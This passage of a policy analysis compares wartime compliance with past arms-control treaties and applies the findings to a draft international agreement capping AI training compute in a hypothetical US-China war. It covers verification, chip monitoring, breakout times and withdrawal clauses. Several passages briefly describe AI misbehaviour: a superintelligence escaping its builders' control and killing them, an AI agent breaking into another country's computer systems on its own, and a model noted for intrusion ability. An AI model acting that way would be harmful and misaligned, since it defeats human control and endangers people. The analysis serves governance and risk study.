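| Mine ban, Ukraine, 2022–26 | Yes | No | Partly | Open | High | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| NPT, Iran, 2025–26 | Yes | Unknown | Mostly not | Open | High | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

### What tracks compliance

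Legal survival does not explain which states complied. In 11 of the 16 cases, the agreement clearly stayed in force throughout. States broke it in five of those cases and largely kept it in five, and nobody outside Iran can be sure whether it was kept in the eleventh. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of past arms control by the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise found that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success.

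The explanation that best fits the record is how much states had to gain by breaking the agreement. They kept it in all six cases where they had little to gain. Where they had a lot to gain, the outcome is known in four cases, and they stopped complying in all four.

Where the gain was moderate, whether the victim could reply in kind seems to have decided the outcome. The four gas cases are a good comparison because the weapon is the same in each. Germany in 1915, Italy in Ethiopia and Iraq in the 1980s used gas on enemies that could not yet answer with it, while the European powers of 1939–45 held back from using it against enemies that could. The Indus treaty is the exception, since Pakistan cannot reply in kind, but India has lacked the canals to take much of the water.

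In the other cases, the threat of retaliation was neither necessary nor sufficient. Switzerland could not have retaliated in kind against a German invasion, but Germany still did not invade. Russia was already laying mines, so Ukraine would not have prompted it to start by breaking the ban.

These scores risk being circular. Anyone who knows that Germany invaded Belgium will tend to rate the route through it as valuable. The best protection against this is evidence from before the outcome, which exists for some cases. American officials judged in April 1982 that Argentina had little to gain in Antarctica, and Churchill's advisers told him in 1944 that gas would not be decisive. The low scores for New START and the bullet ban rely more on hindsight.

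The visibility of a breach made surprisingly little difference. Germany invaded Belgium and used chlorine gas at Ypres even though neither act could be hidden. The New START limits seem to have roughly held even though satellites could not count warheads. But parties cannot retaliate for a breach they have not noticed, and a hidden breach would appear in the table as compliance.

CNAS puts more weight on clear rules, arguing that outright bans hold better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. It suggests that a complete ban on submarines might have worked. The two agreements with the vaguest limits, the Hague gas ban and the submarine rule, both failed. But states also broke or dropped five agreements with clear limits, and a complete submarine ban would have required Germany to give up its best weapon against British shipping. A clear limit probably helps mainly when states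 already have some reason to respect it.

Rules written for wartime did no better than others. States kept only five of the 11. Peacetime limits look stronger in the table than they probably are, because Russia and the United States were not fighting each other. Of the peacetime caps on weapons, only the naval treaty had main parties that were fighting a major war, and they suspended it within a month. Only Belgium had a guarantor that could have acted, and its neutrality held once and failed once.

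Treaty procedures, such as meetings and inspections, followed a different pattern from compliance. They continued in Antarctica and between India and Pakistan, where they required little more than meeting and exchanging information. They largely stopped where a government had to open military bases, nuclear plants or river works to a country or agency it regarded as hostile.

### Two hard pairs

In the Second World War, submarines offered a greater advantage than gas, their victims had less scope to retaliate, and the rule on them was vaguer. Any of these differences could explain why the submarine rule failed and the gas rule held, so comparing the two weapons cannot show which difference mattered most. The comparison is evidence against legal obligation as the main explanation, because the United States broke the submarine rule even though it was the only one of the two that legally bound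 it.

Italy provides a cleaner comparison, since the same army under the same treaty used gas on Ethiopians but not on the British. Italy also considered the Ethiopians uncivilised, but Germany considered the Soviets inferior and still did not use gas against them in battle, which suggests that the enemy's ability to retaliate mattered more.

Belgium and Switzerland had similar guarantees, and an invasion of either would have been equally obvious, so these factors don't explain why only Belgium was invaded. Belgium's larger army did not save it in 1940. The remaining explanations are the value of the route through each country and the benefits of leaving it alone. Comparing Belgium in 1870 with Belgium in 1914 is less informative, because in 1914 Germany needed the route more and Britain was slower to commit itself, and either change could account for the invasion.

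### Nine decades of wars

The political scientist James Morrow assembled a much larger set of cases in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), which covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's treatment of one enemy on one subject, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The nine subjects also include chemical and biological weapons, civilians, bombing and conduct at sea. Morrow and his assistants rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, then sorted the cases into four levels of compliance. Of 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent non-compliance.

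Compliance depended most on the subject of the agreement. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those protecting civilians, a gap of about one full level of compliance after Morrow allowed for other factors. He explains the gap by who is able to break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner against orders, but soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it. The enemy may mistake violations by individuals for government policy and retaliate. Similarly, when a German captain sank the *Athenia* against his orders, the British concluded that Germany had abandoned the submarine rule.

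The record for gas somewhat overstates restraint, though. Morrow counted a state as complying if the specialist literature reported no use of gas. He included states that had no gas, reasoning that they could have made some. For many of them, compliance may have required no restraint.

Reciprocity was the next most important factor. Morrow compared how well the two sides of each war complied on each subject. Their compliance was at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases and differed by more than one level in only 76. The pattern remained when he used statistical methods to separate one side's influence on the other from other reasons enemies might behave alike, such as the bitterness of the war.

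Ratification had a less obvious effect. In the raw figures, states that had ratified the relevant treaty behaved about as well as states that had not, but two effects appeared once Morrow accounted for other factors. When both enemies had ratified, they responded to each other's violations between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Democracies that had ratified also showed some restraint of their own. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group, partly because of their bombing campaigns, which no treaty in force addressed. Ratification did not lead non-democracies to show similar restraint, and Morrow's article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* reports the same result.

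Compliance was worst when only one of the two enemies had ratified the treaty. This is the case with the mine ban, which Ukraine has ratified but Russia has not, though the data end decades before their war.

Morrow also found that the daily risk of a first violation is highest on the first day of a war. It falls by more than half within a month and to about an eighth of its initial level within a year. Once one side has committed a violation, there is about a five-in-six chance that the other will commit one within five days. This timing does not prove retaliation, since some of the second violations might have happened anyway.

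Morrow found only nine cases in which serious violations began after the first year of a war. Just one of the violators had already clearly lost, and none was clearly winning. These cases give little support to the idea that losing states break rules late in a war out of desperation, or to Morrow's own theory, which predicted that winners would. In at least 11 of the unexpected early breaches, Morrow judged that the violator stood to gain even if the victim responded in kind. One was Japan's use of gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

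Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, keeps the main conclusions. In a comment on the book, *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, the law professor Eric Posner adds that a state may break a rule that disadvantages its enemy, because the state cannot expect the enemy to follow it. This fits Britain's position on submarines fairly well, since Britain planned to arm its merchant ships in case Germany ignored a rule that favoured the British fleet.

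States rarely seem to have answered a violation on one subject with violations on another. Morrow tested 28 possible links between subjects and found only five that were even weakly significant, two of them in the wrong direction. This may help explain why the gas ban held on the Eastern Front while the rules on prisoners collapsed. But Morrow's data cover only conduct in war, so they cannot show how a cap on missiles or warships would fare.

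### Promises, exits and inspectors

A guarantor's promise resembles an alliance, so research on alliances gives a rough idea of how often states keep such promises in war. The estimates vary widely. Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) reviews two studies from the 1980s that asked only whether states joined their allies' wars, and put the figure at 27 and 23 per cent. A later study counted only wars in which the treaty's promises applied, and found 74.5 per cent for 1816 to 1945. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found 50 per cent overall and, according to Storm, 41 per cent for defence pacts alone. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the newest estimate, about two-thirds over two centuries. It finds lower reliability after 1945, especially for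 alliances with many members, but attributes this to a few closely related cases.

Storm's main objection is that these studies test an alliance only when a war breaks out, so they leave out alliances that prevent an attack. These studies would therefore omit Britain's 1870 promise to defend Belgium. They also count help only if the ally enters the war. By this measure, the United States has not honoured any alliance commitment since 1945.

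Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, argue that a state's reliability as an ally depends on its strategic situation and its opportunities to back out, not on whether it is a democracy. This fits the Belgian case but contrasts with Morrow's finding that ratification restrains democracies in particular. Both findings could be right, because fighting for an ally is a very different commitment from sparing an enemy.

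The statistics on treaty design describe the text of treaties more than the behaviour of states. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that 70 per cent of a sample of international agreements allow withdrawal and 19 per cent have escape clauses. Only 13 agreements, around 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. She argues that details such as notice periods prevent states from using these provisions opportunistically. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) report in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of the agreements in her sample depart from the default notice period of 12 months.

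In these cases, withdrawal terms affected how states stopped complying more than whether they did. Ukraine could not leave the mine ban in wartime, so it broke the ban while still a party. India had no right to withdraw from the Indus treaty unilaterally and put it in abeyance. Iran could leave the NPT on three months' notice but has stayed in and kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium.

Oversight is also a poor guide to wartime compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, which Wan, Tefera and colleagues produced at a two-day research event in April 2026, classifies 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements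 without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse when trust declines. But they did not measure whether agreements survived war, and the Geneva Protocol held between the European powers even though it has no inspectors.

### What the comparison misses

Six features with two values each can combine in 64 ways, so 16 cases are far too few to separate their effects. The cases are also not independent, because four concern gas, about half involve Germany, and governments applied lessons from one war to the next.

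States also tend to accept restrictions that they expect to keep. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 failed to agree on an arms freeze but banned a gas shell that no army had. India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, but their agreement does not cover cities. Treaties therefore look more effective than they are, because some of the restraint would have happened without them. This also complicates Morrow's findings on ratification. He treats ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to comply, but that intention may then explain its compliance better than the treaty does.

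Relying on famous cases creates another bias, whose direction is hard to judge. The ban on permanently blinding lasers, which CNAS considers a notable success, gets little attention because nothing dramatic has happened. Some failures have probably been forgotten too, since Morrow could find almost no information about conduct in some of the more obscure wars. A study of wartime compliance would also miss any arms limit that helped prevent a war.

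### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A wartime comparison also misses treaties that states broke in peacetime. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and ratified it in 1975, at about the same time as it was greatly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

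The convention had no inspections that might have settled the matter. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that it took defectors to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Without inspections, Soviet officials could also assume that the United States had a secret programme of its own. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled believing this until he toured American sites in 1991.

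If the Soviet Union had fought NATO in the 1980s without using these weapons, the convention would have appeared to hold in wartime. Morrow's method would have given the same result, because it records what states did to their enemies, not what they stockpiled.

The Soviet programme makes visibility look more important than it does in the table. Most of the wartime breaches were invasions, gas attacks or sinkings, which the victims could hardly overlook. But a party can secretly break a ban on possession for years before a war begins, and by then an enemy that kept the ban may have no time to catch up.

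### Which theories survive

Self-interest explains most of the record, including why compliance depended on what a party stood to gain, why the use of gas depended on whether the enemy could retaliate, and why violations came early. It can also produce restraint without a treaty. CNAS recounts that Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it. But self-interest does not fully explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945, when Japan could barely retaliate.

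The evidence counts against the idea that states hold back out of general moral principle. If it were right, democracies should have behaved well whether or not they had ratified a treaty, but Morrow found that they did not. He also found only seven cases in which a state kept treating wounded enemies humanely while the other side committed frequent, serious violations. A narrower claim is still plausible: the stigma on a particular weapon can make leaders reluctant to use it and armed forces slow to prepare for it. The main evidence for this comes from gas.

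Treaty design seems to have a modest effect on compliance, mostly by helping states recognise and respond to a breach, but even this is uncertain. Morrow found that when both sides had ratified, it made little difference whether a violation was clearly illegal, but only ten of those cases involved a real legal dispute. Design had more influence on whether a treaty could resume. The 1936 naval treaty expired during the war and New START expired before its inspections could restart, whereas the submarine rule had no time limit and is still in force.

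The most useful cases for deciding between the theories are those in which they predict different outcomes. Suppose a state would gain a lot from using a banned weapon and had no reason to fear retaliation or outside punishment. The self-interest theory predicts that it would use the weapon. If it refrained, and its records showed officials rejecting the idea as illegal or shameful, that would be good evidence for norms. The invasion of Japan, had it taken place, might have provided such a case.

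Testing the effect of treaty design would require a war in which one clear rule and one vague rule restricted equally valuable weapons. Historians could also learn more from the existing cases by estimating the gain from each breach using only documents written before anyone knew the outcome.

In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton notes that studies of past wars have produced conflicting results, and uses a survey experiment to test whether public opinion pressures governments to comply. The results gave qualified support to the view that democracies may obey the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same. However, the experiment cannot show how long public support for compliance would last among people who were losing a war.

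## What a war would do to limits on AI development

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may develop, so nobody has seen how war affects such a limit. By early December 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had agreed only to hold talks, set up a channel for AI incidents and keep humans in control of some military decisions.

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and talked about export controls instead. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Mythos, a model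 from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, after which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to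 keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted a much stricter agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe.

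The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, a low limit that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, because such training could produce a dangerous system within the compute limit.

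To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires governments to gather nearly all AI chips in places that inspectors can watch. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared site. Each party must submit a register of its clusters, with their locations and number of chips, and update it every 90 days. Owners can still use the chips for permitted purposes, mainly running existing models.

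### The first days of a war

Suppose this agreement has been in force for several years when the United States and China go to war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. The draft has no clause on war, although it lets a party leave on 12 months' notice and authorises attacks on forbidden AI projects. Under the general law, the case for keeping a cap in force between two countries at war is weak. The agreement's many other parties and its permanent technical body would strengthen that case somewhat.

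The agreement's governing council would stop working almost at once. The United States and China are its first members, and it needs consensus for any new measure, including a surprise inspection. Each country's inspectors would leave the other's data centres, probably within days.

The inspectors' departure could put both countries in breach even if neither trained any AI. If the technical body decides that it can no longer verify what a site's chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Two countries at war would be very unlikely to shut down most of their AI for that reason. Either could veto the technical body's decision, but its enemy could still cite the running chips as a reason to stop complying.

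The armed forces would want AI chips too. American law lets the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, and a 2010 Chinese law lets the state requisition civilian property for defence. Fighting around Taiwan would also cut off most new supplies, making existing chips more valuable.

Armed forces could meet much of this demand legally, because the draft lets them run existing models to analyse intelligence or plan supplies. But they would also want to retrain those models on new sensor data and enemy tactics, which the draft bans above 10^23 FLOP. They could also remove chips from the monitored sites. Owners normally have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, but they can make emergency transfers for "safety or security reasons" and report them afterwards.

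### Data centres under attack

The register would give each side a list of the other's most valuable computing sites. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated partly so that they are easier to disable if a party breaks the rules, but concentrating them would also make them easier for an enemy to destroy.

Belligerents have already attacked data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* notes that such sites have guards and fences but no defences against missiles. A second disruption in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. In September the company acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net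 Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

The strikes are good evidence that a belligerent will attack commercial data centres within its reach, but weaker evidence about a war between the United States and China. Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases, not trying to stop anyone from training AI. Neither Bahrain nor the UAE has nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre in Virginia would be far more dangerous for China, which might prefer cyberattacks or sabotage of the power supply.

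Efforts to protect data centres from attack could damage the agreement as much as the attacks themselves. The UAE is considering dispersing a major AI data-centre project and using underground facilities, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A country at war would have the same reason to disperse and bury its chips. But the MIRI draft requires chips to be kept at a manageable number of sites that inspectors can reach easily. The enemy also could not tell whether a government was moving chips to protect them or to train AI in secret.

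### How fast a party could break out

A site's training time is the total compute divided by the speed of its chips. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9×10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming that chips achieve 40 per cent of this, because they spend part of their time waiting for data, 100,000 H100s together perform about 4×10^19 FLOP per second. They reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours, and 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 29 days.

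| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding the site, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years | Probably difficult |

These figures hold only if the chips are undamaged, have power and a fast network, and run without serious interruptions, and if the staff have the program and training data ready. They leave out failed attempts and the further training and testing that make a new model useful, which could easily take longer than the run itself. On the other hand, in one of their examples Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at 50 per cent of their peak speed. On those assumptions, 100,000 H100s would need only about 3 hours for the smaller run and 12 days for the larger.

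Research could shorten these times further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If secret research kept up that pace for two years of war, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that needed 9×10^24 FLOP when the war began.

Building a site takes much longer than using one. A large new data centre more often takes one to three years, though in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had installed 100,000 H100 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. Amazon was still replacing damaged equipment in the UAE six months after the strikes. A country that lost its large sites but saved the chips might therefore need months to break out, and one that lost both might need years.

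Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout could take "a decade or more" if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. Their agreement keeps both so that people can go on using existing AI, which makes its breakout time much shorter than that of the Washington Treaty's limit on battleships.

### Suspicion without inspectors

After the inspectors left, each side would have to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted communications. An outside observer can detect a large site's heat and power use, but these give only limited clues about whether it is training a new model or running an old one. One safeguard suggested in the draft is slow connections between groups of chips, because training requires the groups to exchange far more data than running a model does. But the owner could install faster cables after the inspectors had gone.

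A government that kept to the limit could not easily prove it. Its enemy would know that a few weeks of cheating might be enough, and that if it waited for firm evidence, it might find out too late. As with Iran's uranium, failing to detect a breach would not be good evidence of compliance.

### Why the limits would probably fail

In the wars compared earlier, states stopped complying in every case with a known outcome where they had a lot to gain from a breach. AI might offer a larger gain than any of the weapons in those wars. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the claim that AI could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one country get its way on everything that matters indefinitely. They stress that this may be impossible, since the country would also need to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. But rivals might still act out of fear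 of it. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his government's term for AI.

Fear of retaliation would also restrain governments less than it did with gas. An army that used gas in 1940 could expect the enemy to notice and use gas in return, but a government training an AI system in secret might expect to finish before anyone found out. If the system then gave that government a decisive advantage, the enemy might never be able to retaliate.

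The agreement would also be hard to restore after the war. Navies can scrap warships, and Ukraine can destroy its landmines, but a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide. A restored agreement could ban further training, but it could not ensure that every copy of a wartime model was gone. A country with a decisive advantage also might not accept the old limits again.

### Why they could hold

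The opposing argument is that nobody could use superintelligence as a weapon. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over opponents. He argues that a superintelligence that did not share its builder's goals would kill the builder "along with the rest of the world". This would be as true in war as in peace, so a government that believed it would have nothing to gain from breaking the ban, even if it was losing the war.

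But few leaders are likely to be certain, and a war could make them accept more risk. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. A leader might value victory at 100, the present peace at 95, defeat at 10 and extinction at 0, and expect superintelligence to bring victory if it stays under control and extinction if it doesn't. In peacetime, this leader should build it only if the chance of losing control is below 5 per cent. Facing certain defeat, the same leader should build it at any chance below 90 per cent.

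The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value the leader assigns to extinction. If that value is minus 1,000 instead of 0, the wartime threshold drops from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent, and a leader who accepts the 10 per cent estimate would hold back even when losing. The argument for restraint therefore depends on both how likely leaders think disaster is and how much worse than defeat they consider it.

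Whether a government at war holds back from building superintelligence also depends on what it thinks the enemy believes about the danger. Holding back prevents disaster only if the enemy holds back too. A government that fears superintelligence but thinks its enemy does not may try to destroy the enemy's data centres. If it cannot, it may decide to build superintelligence first and try to control it.

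Leaders' public statements in 2026 offer little reassurance. Mint reports that Trump has consistently dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but this does not mean he thinks superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The alarm over Mythos was mostly about its use in cyberattacks, which gives governments a reason to want their own AI as well as to fear an enemy's.

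Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept their draft. Signing it would be some evidence that the two countries' leaders had come to fear superintelligence. But Patell and Guest point out that a country's intentions can change with its leaders, and the leaders who later fought the war might not share the signatories' fears. The pause is also meant to give researchers time to learn how to control superintelligence. The more progress they appeared to make, the more easily a wartime government could persuade itself that building it was safe.

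Doubt about the benefits of a new AI model could also restrain leaders. A government unsure whether the model would help in time might use its chips to run its existing models instead. Such doubt would restrain leaders most in a short war, and even then only if nobody expected a decisive advantage from a new model.

### Can treaties restrain AI at all?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that agreements to limit AI would fail even in peacetime. They believe China would sign to cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. They also say China wants limits because it is behind. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, without any change an inspector could see. They would rather use export controls to deny China advanced chips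 and the equipment to make them.

Their objection to verification is strong against rules on how people use AI but weaker against a limit on training, because training needs thousands of expensive chips made in very few factories. Their own proposal depends on tracking those chips, although they concede that some get past current export controls. They also assume that China's leaders see advanced AI only as a source of power. If those leaders came to think that superintelligence would escape their control too, they would have much less reason to cheat.

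Other sceptics point out that North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway. They add that a flawed AI treaty would stop the most careful developers while secret state programmes continued, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did under the 1972 convention. Defenders reply that North Korea first tested a bomb about 21 years after joining the treaty, so the treaty may have slowed it down. They also argue that treaties, like domestic laws, work to the extent that someone enforces them.

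The sceptics have good examples of treaties failing to stop a determined state, but these don't show that treaties never restrain anyone. Their more serious point about a wartime limit on AI training is that, in a war between the United States and China, the two countries expected to lead enforcement would be fighting each other. Each would suspect that the other's accusations of violations were a pretext for bombing its data centres.

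### Narrower rules

The rules that the two governments have actually discussed would demand much less of them in a war than a limit on training.

| Rule | Gain from breaking it in war | Could the enemy see a breach? | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Possibly very high | Probably not in time | Naval building limits, but with a much shorter breakout time |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Probably low | No | Ban on expanding bullets |
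| Human involvement in major operations | Could become high | Rarely | Submarine rule |
| Notification of AI incidents | Low | Sometimes | US–Russian missile launch notices |

States that agree to keep nuclear launch under human control give up something they hardly want, as they did when they banned expanding bullets. A leader has little reason to let a computer start a nuclear war, especially when the fighting makes false alarms more likely. The main exception is a government that fears an enemy strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. But an enemy can't check compliance by examining launch software, as it can with a captured bullet.

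Human involvement in all major military operations would be harder to maintain. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and an officer who approves hundreds of machine-selected targets an hour is arguably involved. The naval powers also left "merchant ship" undefined. Waiting for a human decision could also lead to deaths if the enemy's weapons fired without one, just as surfacing to search a ship endangered a submarine's crew. Each side could then relax the rule a little at a time and blame the other.

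Incident notification probably has the best chance of lasting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger for a notification would be one country's AI agent breaking into the other's computer systems on its own. During a war, the victim would take this for a deliberate attack, much as the British took the sinking of the *Athenia* for German policy. If Germany had promptly admitted the mistake instead of lying about it, Britain might have reacted differently.

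A wartime government might also lie about an AI incident, or keep quiet to avoid revealing what its systems can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. The American and Russian hotlines and launch notices have survived the war in Ukraine, but the two countries have not fought each other. India and Pakistan are a closer test because they fought each other in 2025 and continued to exchange lists of their nuclear sites afterward, though those lists reveal much less than a useful report on an AI accident would.

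## Clauses and safeguards that could carry an AI agreement through a war

If the United States and China went to war, an agreement between them to limit AI training would probably fail early. Drafters could try to prevent this by including wartime terms, or by changing what each country can physically do once inspectors leave. Neither the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI nor the terms Finke recommends cover a war between the main parties.

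### What the text could say

| Choice | Typical wording | Precedent | Record in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | 1963 test ban | Lawyers disagree about whether war suspends it |
| Wartime suspension clause | A party at war may suspend its obligations until the fighting ends | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1936 | Parties began using the 1936 version on the day Britain declared war |
| Wartime withdrawal bar | No withdrawal takes effect until the conflict ends | Mine Ban Convention | Ukraine is still bound but does not comply |
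| Supreme-interests clause | A party may leave on notice if extraordinary events endanger its highest interests | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Iran has not used it, but keeps inspectors out |
| Separate wartime agreement | The parties promise not to do one particular thing to each other | Geneva Protocol, India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear sites | Mixed for gas, apparently good for nuclear sites |
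| Automatic resumption | Obligations return when the fighting ends | Naval treaty of 1922 | Untested, because nobody suspended that treaty |

Leaving war out of an AI agreement is the easiest choice to negotiate, because neither government has to discuss a war that its armed forces may be planning for. But on the first day of that war, lawyers on each side could cite self-defence as grounds for suspending the limit. Neither government would know whether the other still considered itself bound, so each would probably prepare for the other to break the limit.

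A clause suspending the whole agreement in wartime would work less well for AI than it did for battleships. Britain still needed years to build a battleship after it suspended the naval limits in 1939, but a country with enough chips already installed could exceed the MIRI limit a hundredfold within about a month.

A narrower suspension might work better. An army adapting older models to a new enemy might want to exceed the MIRI draft's limit on retraining. A clause could raise that limit from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP in wartime while keeping the ban on larger runs. Article XXII of the 1922 naval treaty similarly kept some duties in force for belligerents. The higher limit would remove one understandable reason for breaking the agreement. But once inspectors had left, neither side could tell whether the other was doing modest retraining or a run a hundred times larger.

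A clause barring withdrawal during war would leave neither country a lawful way out on the first day of fighting. After Ukraine's experience with Article 20(3) of the Mine Ban Convention, drafters would be wise to rule out suspension in the same sentence. They should also limit the bar to wars between the parties. The United States was fighting Iran in 2026, and a bar covering any armed conflict could have locked it into an AI agreement because of a war unrelated to AI or China. The main weakness of a bar, as with landmines, is that it gives countries a reason to withdraw before a war starts. In a crisis over Taiwan, a notice of withdrawal would itself alarm the other side.

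### Four months' notice

Much depends on how much notice a party must give before withdrawing under a supreme-interests clause. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties would need to be free to resume development in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction now planned for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre will take 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four months, so Finke uses the shorter time. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 agreements.

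Finke's reasoning, which was not about a war between the parties, does not carry over well to one. The United States and China would already have large data centres, since an agreement like MIRI's lets them keep running older models. The danger would come from a training run, which takes much less time than a construction project. In the four months before a withdrawal took effect, 100,000 H100 chips could complete four consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the notice period should match the time the threat takes to develop, as it does in Finke's scenario, then between these belligerents it should be a month at most, which would restrain hardly anyone.

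Notice could also make a war more dangerous. A government that gave notice on the first day would tell its enemy when it intended to start training. The enemy would have four months to bomb the data centres, and good reason to suspect the training had already begun. Notice would be more useful in a crisis that had not yet become a war, because the two governments could spend the four months negotiating.

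The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. Under Article XV, a withdrawing country must also move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory, to a place the agreement's governing council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Other parties may still attack the country afterwards if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties. No country at war would give up most of its AI for the right to leave lawfully, so a belligerent that wanted to train larger models would break the agreement.

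### When the enforcers fight each other

The MIRI draft's enforcement articles make most sense when the United States and China act together against a third country. The agreement's governing body, the Executive Council, can act only if both agree, so it could not use its powers against either one without that country's consent. The Council decides whether a party has broken the agreement, and it can call for sanctions or require the party to give up AI hardware. Article VII also allows for chips with remote switches, so that the Council can disable them if it cannot verify compliance.

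As an exception, Article XII lets any single party take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that another country is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker does not need the Council's prior approval, but it must act proportionately, try measures such as sanctions first unless time is short, and publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the action as a pretext for wider military aims. The parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, and this promise appears to bind even the country under attack.

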